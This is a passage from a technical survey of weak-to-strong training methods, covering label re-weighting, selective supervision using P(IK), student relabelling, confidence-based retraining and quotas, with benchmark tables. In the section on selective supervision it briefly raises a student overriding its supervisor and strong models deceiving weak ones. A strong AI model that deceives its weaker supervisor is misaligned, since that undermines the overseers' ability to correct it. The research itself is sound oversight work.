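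Guo and Yang used the same four datasets and four pairs of models for both methods. The students' average accuracy was:

| Dataset | All labels, equal weight | Filtered, same number of examples | Re-weighted, same number of examples | Filtered, all variations | Re-weighted, all variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 82.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% | 86.2% | 85.6% |
| MMLU | 49.7% | 50.5% | 52.6% | 50.9% | 52.3% |
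| ETHICS | 67.0% | 81.6% | 74.1% | 81.3% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.4% |

With all variations included, filtering did better in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model pair, re-weighting did better in five, and one was a tie. With the same number of examples, re-weighting was 7.5 points behind filtering on ETHICS, which suggests that wrong labels can hurt training even at a lower weight. But re-weighting beat filtering on MMLU with all four model pairs. MMLU had the smallest pool, about 1,500 questions spread over 57 subjects, so discarding half of them may have hurt more there, though one dataset is too little evidence to establish this.

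Re-weighting needs as many queries to the supervisor as the entropy filter does, and Guo and Yang warn that the changed loss may slow convergence.

Weights can also apply to single steps of a solution. *DC-W2S* (2026) trains a model to score each reasoning step in biology problems and gives each weak label a reliability between 0 and 1, based on two measures of consensus. Its theory extends the expansion bounds by defining label noise as the average of one minus the reliability, so two steps with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 have a noise level of 30%. This assumes that the reliabilities are calibrated.

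### Labels from the student during training

The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added in 2023 already lets the student's opinion count. On a yes-or-no question, it replaces the weak label with a blend:

training target = (1 − a) × weak label + a × student's own answer

The student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1, and the weight a is usually 0.5. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student predicts yes, the target becomes 0.65. The weight doesn't depend on how likely the student is to be right.

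*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) makes this choice separately for each question. (This is a different Lang from the one who worked on the cut statistic and the expansion theorems.) The method has four steps.

1. The strong model answers questions from another dataset with known answers. In the main experiments this was ARC, a set of science questions. Each question then gets the label "I know" or "I don't know", depending on whether the model was right.
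2. The strong model learns to predict that label from the question. Its output is called P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.
3. If P(IK) is above 0.8 on a weakly labelled question, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. The supervisor's confidence plays no part in this decision.
4. Otherwise the weak label stays, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

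The adjustment uses the other questions in the current training batch:

new label = 0.9 × weak label + 0.1 × average label of the batch

The average gives more weight to questions with similar internal representations, and it includes the student's own labels for questions the student can already answer. With these settings, the adjustment can reverse a weak label only if the label's probability is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

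Lang, Huang and Li tested the method on three datasets, each converted to judging whether a proposed answer is right. The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Supervisor and task | Weak supervisor | All weak labels | Best of five other methods | Selective | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
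| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective supervision came first every time, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.4 points. SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions, so a one-point lead there is about one standard error.

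Part of the gain came from the extra correct answers. In one variant, the student learned from the ARC answers but trained on every weak label unchanged. With the Qwen supervisor, this variant gained 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA over ordinary training. The full method gained about 2.5 points on each, so choosing and adjusting the labels added about 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The classifier also has to transfer to the new questions. Trained on ARC, it separated questions the student knew from those it didn't with an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on the other two datasets. On GSM8K the AUC was 0.48, so the method would have overruled weak labels on arithmetic problems roughly at random. Training the classifier on GSM8K raised the AUC only to 0.69.

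Selective supervision keeps every question in training, so it doesn't change the mix of questions. However, it lets the student override its supervisor, which is a concern if the supervision is meant to correct the student. Lang, Huang and Li acknowledge that the classifier might not be robust if strong models deceive weak ones.

The student's labels aren't always better training data than the weak labels, even when more of them are correct. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025), in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, trained Qwen students on eight tasks at once. They then had each student relabel all its training questions and trained a second student on the new labels. The second student did worse than one trained on the original weak labels, and combining both sets didn't beat the weak labels alone. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence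 and a lack of variety in the student's answers. They didn't filter those answers, so their result agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that adding unfiltered student answers never improved on the first stage.

Zhou and colleagues' method keeps all the supervisor's labels but uses them in two stages. The student trains first on the full set and then on a selected subset, so doubtful examples influence only the first stage. A separate classifier selects the subset after being trained to distinguish answers on which the supervisor and student agree from the student's answers where they disagree. With a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, the method recovered about 50% of the performance gap, compared with about 30% for ordinary training. Skipping the first stage lowered the score for all three pairs of models tested, which suggests that the unselected labels were useful. However, the classifier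 relies on agreement as a sign of correctness, so it can select mistakes that the student has copied from the supervisor.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

In another two-stage method, the student's confidence determines which weak labels it is trained on again. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) introduced the method for image datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the correct label. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 95% of the original training images show waterbirds over water or landbirds over land. A supervisor trained on these images can score well by relying on the background, but it will then often misclassify the minority of birds in the other setting.

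The minority may also be rarer or more common in the student's unlabelled images than in the supervisor's training set. Liu and colleagues analyse this mismatch for linear models trained on pretrained features. Let m_w, m_s and m_t be the minority's share of the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data. Their errors, above the unavoidable minimum, are then

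supervisor's error = C × (k + (m_t − m_w)² × D)

student's error = C × (1 + (m_s − m_w)² × D)

- C grows with the noise in the supervisor's training labels and shrinks as the supervisor gets more examples.
- D measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's representation.
- k is at least 2 and is larger when the supervisor represents the groups in a more complicated way.

In this case, the student does best when its data has the same mix as the supervisor's, even if the test data has a different mix. Suppose the minority makes up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, and k is 3. The supervisor's error is then C × (3 + 0.01D) and the student's is C × (1 + 0.09D). If D is above 25, the student has a higher error than its supervisor, and no amount of extra data with the same mix will help.

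The best mix changes when the two representations overlap. In one simulation where the supervisor's minority share was 10%, the best minority share for the student rose from 10% to 34% as the groups became more distinct in the student's representation.

This result suggests that the shift from confidence filtering may help when the filter removes kinds of question that were rare in the supervisor's training data, because this brings the student's mix of questions closer to the supervisor's. Removing the same questions moves the mixes apart if the supervisor trained on balanced data.

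Experiments with four image datasets and ten pairs of models mostly agreed with the theory. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, adding minority images to the student's data increased the student's lead over the supervisor in 36 of 40 cases. When the supervisor was trained on skewed data, changing the student's data from skewed to balanced reduced that lead in 32 of 40 cases.

To improve students trained on mismatched data, Liu and colleagues add a second round of training.

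1. The student trains on all the weak labels as usual.
2. The researchers keep the examples on which the student's predictions have the lowest entropy. They try several shares from 20% upwards.
3. The student trains again on those examples. The labels are still the supervisor's, but the loss is more tolerant of errors.

If the student gives the weak label a probability of p, this loss (called generalized cross-entropy) is

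loss = (1 − p^q) / q

As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the usual −log p, which grows without limit as p, the probability the student gives the label, approaches 0. For larger q, an example's influence on training is its usual influence times p^q. At q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a 90% probability keeps 93% of its influence, and one at 1% keeps only 4%. Labels to which the student gives a very low probability therefore have little effect on training.

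The second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of mismatch. The mean relative gain ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. For scale, a relative gain of 7% would raise a student's accuracy from 70% to about 75%. Both parts of the method contributed. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's balanced, using all the examples in the second round lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while going back to the usual loss lowered it by 1 point or less. With the opposite mismatch, the two changes had more similar effects.

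The student and the supervisor can select different examples because they may rely on different features. A supervisor that relies on the background may confidently mislabel a waterbird on land, so a filter based on its confidence would keep the wrong label. A student that recognises the bird may reject that label, and the tolerant loss then limits the label's effect on training. The student may also have high confidence on an image where the supervisor had low confidence, and keep a correct label that the supervisor's filter would have dropped.

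Yet the student's confidence depends partly on the supervisor, since the student has just trained on the supervisor's labels. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, the student's most confident examples came almost entirely from the majority group. Selecting them made the mix of groups less balanced, but accuracy on the worst-scoring group of Waterbirds images still rose by a relative 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the closer match with the supervisor's mix. Another possible cause is label accuracy, because nearly all the confident examples had correct labels. Comparing two training sets with the same mix of groups but different label accuracy would help separate the two effects.

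All these experiments used images and trained only the student's final layer, so it is unclear whether the result extends to language models that learn from complete written solutions.

### Quotas by class, topic or difficulty

A more direct way to limit the shift is to set quotas. The experimenter divides the questions into groups and keeps the most confident examples in each, so that no group can disappear. Quotas differ mainly in what the experimenter must know to set them:

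- **Class:** The experimenter needs the true class frequencies, as in the per-class version of the cut statistic filter.
- **Topic:** The experimenter can often tell a question's topic without knowing its answer, so topic quotas are probably the easiest to set for new data.
- **Difficulty:** Benchmarks may supply ratings, such as the difficulty bands that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used in mathematics. For new questions, the most readily available sign of difficulty is the supervisor's confidence, which is also the score the filter uses.

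Quotas also lower purity when the supervisor is bad at some groups. In the invented pool of 3,000 questions, only 50 of the 1,150 retained questions were hard. Equal quotas would require about 383 questions of each kind, so 333 hard questions would have to come from below the threshold, where 18% of the labels are correct. If the score can't separate right labels from wrong ones below the threshold, overall purity falls from 89% to about 64%, not far above the unfiltered pool's 57%. Keeping just 50 questions of each kind would give about 75% purity but leave only 150 examples.

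A compromise is to set a minimum for each group and choose the remaining examples by confidence. Topic quotas may reduce label accuracy less than difficulty quotas do, provided the supervisor can answer some questions on every topic.

Research on image classifiers offers other ways to protect small groups. In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues list several that need group labels, including giving minority examples more weight, removing some majority examples, and training to reduce the loss of the worst-performing group. If that group's loss is high because its weak labels are wrong, the last method would teach the student more of the supervisor's mistakes.

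### The same trade-off in semi-supervised learning

Before weak-to-strong training existed, researchers faced a similar choice between clean labels and plentiful ones in semi-supervised learning, where a model has correct labels for a few examples and produces its own for many others.

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed threshold. The model predicts the class of a slightly altered image. If it gives one class a probability of at least 0.95, it learns to predict that class for a heavily distorted copy of the same image. Otherwise the image has no effect at that step. The image can still be used later, because the model makes a new prediction each time the image comes up in training. A filter applied once to a supervisor's labels excludes the rejected examples for the rest of training unless they are relabelled.

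*SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) replaces the threshold with a gradual weight. Predictions at or above the model's average confidence μ get full weight, and those below it get

weight = e^(−(confidence − μ)² / (2σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the model's confidence. If μ is 0.8 and σ is 0.1, a prediction with confidence 0.7 has a weight of 0.61 and one at 0.6 has a weight of 0.14. The method updates μ and σ² during training, so the weights adapt as the model improves.

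Neither rule guarantees a balanced mix of classes. *ReMixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) had introduced a correction called distribution alignment, which multiplies each predicted probability by

true class frequency / average predicted frequency

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half the images show cats and half show dogs, but the model's average prediction is 60% cat. A prediction of 55% cat then becomes about 45%, and the label changes to dog. This correction changes labels, whereas a quota changes which examples remain.

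Thresholds and soft weights have transferred to language models most directly, in the filters of Shi and colleagues and the weights of Guo and Yang. Rewording a question for the supervisor is like altering an image, since both test whether the answer stays the same. Lang, Huang and Li also take their adjustment step from semi-supervised learning, along with the assumption that similar examples have similar labels. Distribution alignment is harder to transfer because, although someone can estimate how often classes such as "yes" and "no" occur, the numerical answers to mathematics problems don't form a useful set of classes.

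### The methods compared

The table leaves out any correct answers used to train the supervisor or to choose thresholds and other settings.

| Method | Examples kept | Source of labels | Extra data needed | Effect on the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence filter | Those above the threshold | Supervisor | None | Shifts towards questions the supervisor finds easy |
| Trust function filter | Those with the highest scores | Supervisor | Correct answers to questions in the same format | Shifted towards easier questions in mathematics and chess |
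| Relabelling | Retained set and the discarded questions the student answers consistently | Supervisor and trained student | None | Partly restores the original mix |
| Re-weighting | All, with unequal weights | Supervisor | None | Shifts in the same direction as a filter, but no question disappears |
| Selective supervision | All | Supervisor, or student when P(IK) is high | Correct answers to similar questions | None |
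| All weak labels, then a selected subset | All at first, then the subset | Supervisor | None | None at first, then depends on the selection |
| Retraining on the student's confident examples | All at first, then the confident share | Supervisor | None | Shifted towards the majority group when the supervisor's data were skewed |
| Quotas | Most confident examples in each group | Supervisor | Group of each question and the intended shares | Keeps the chosen shares, but can shift within each group |
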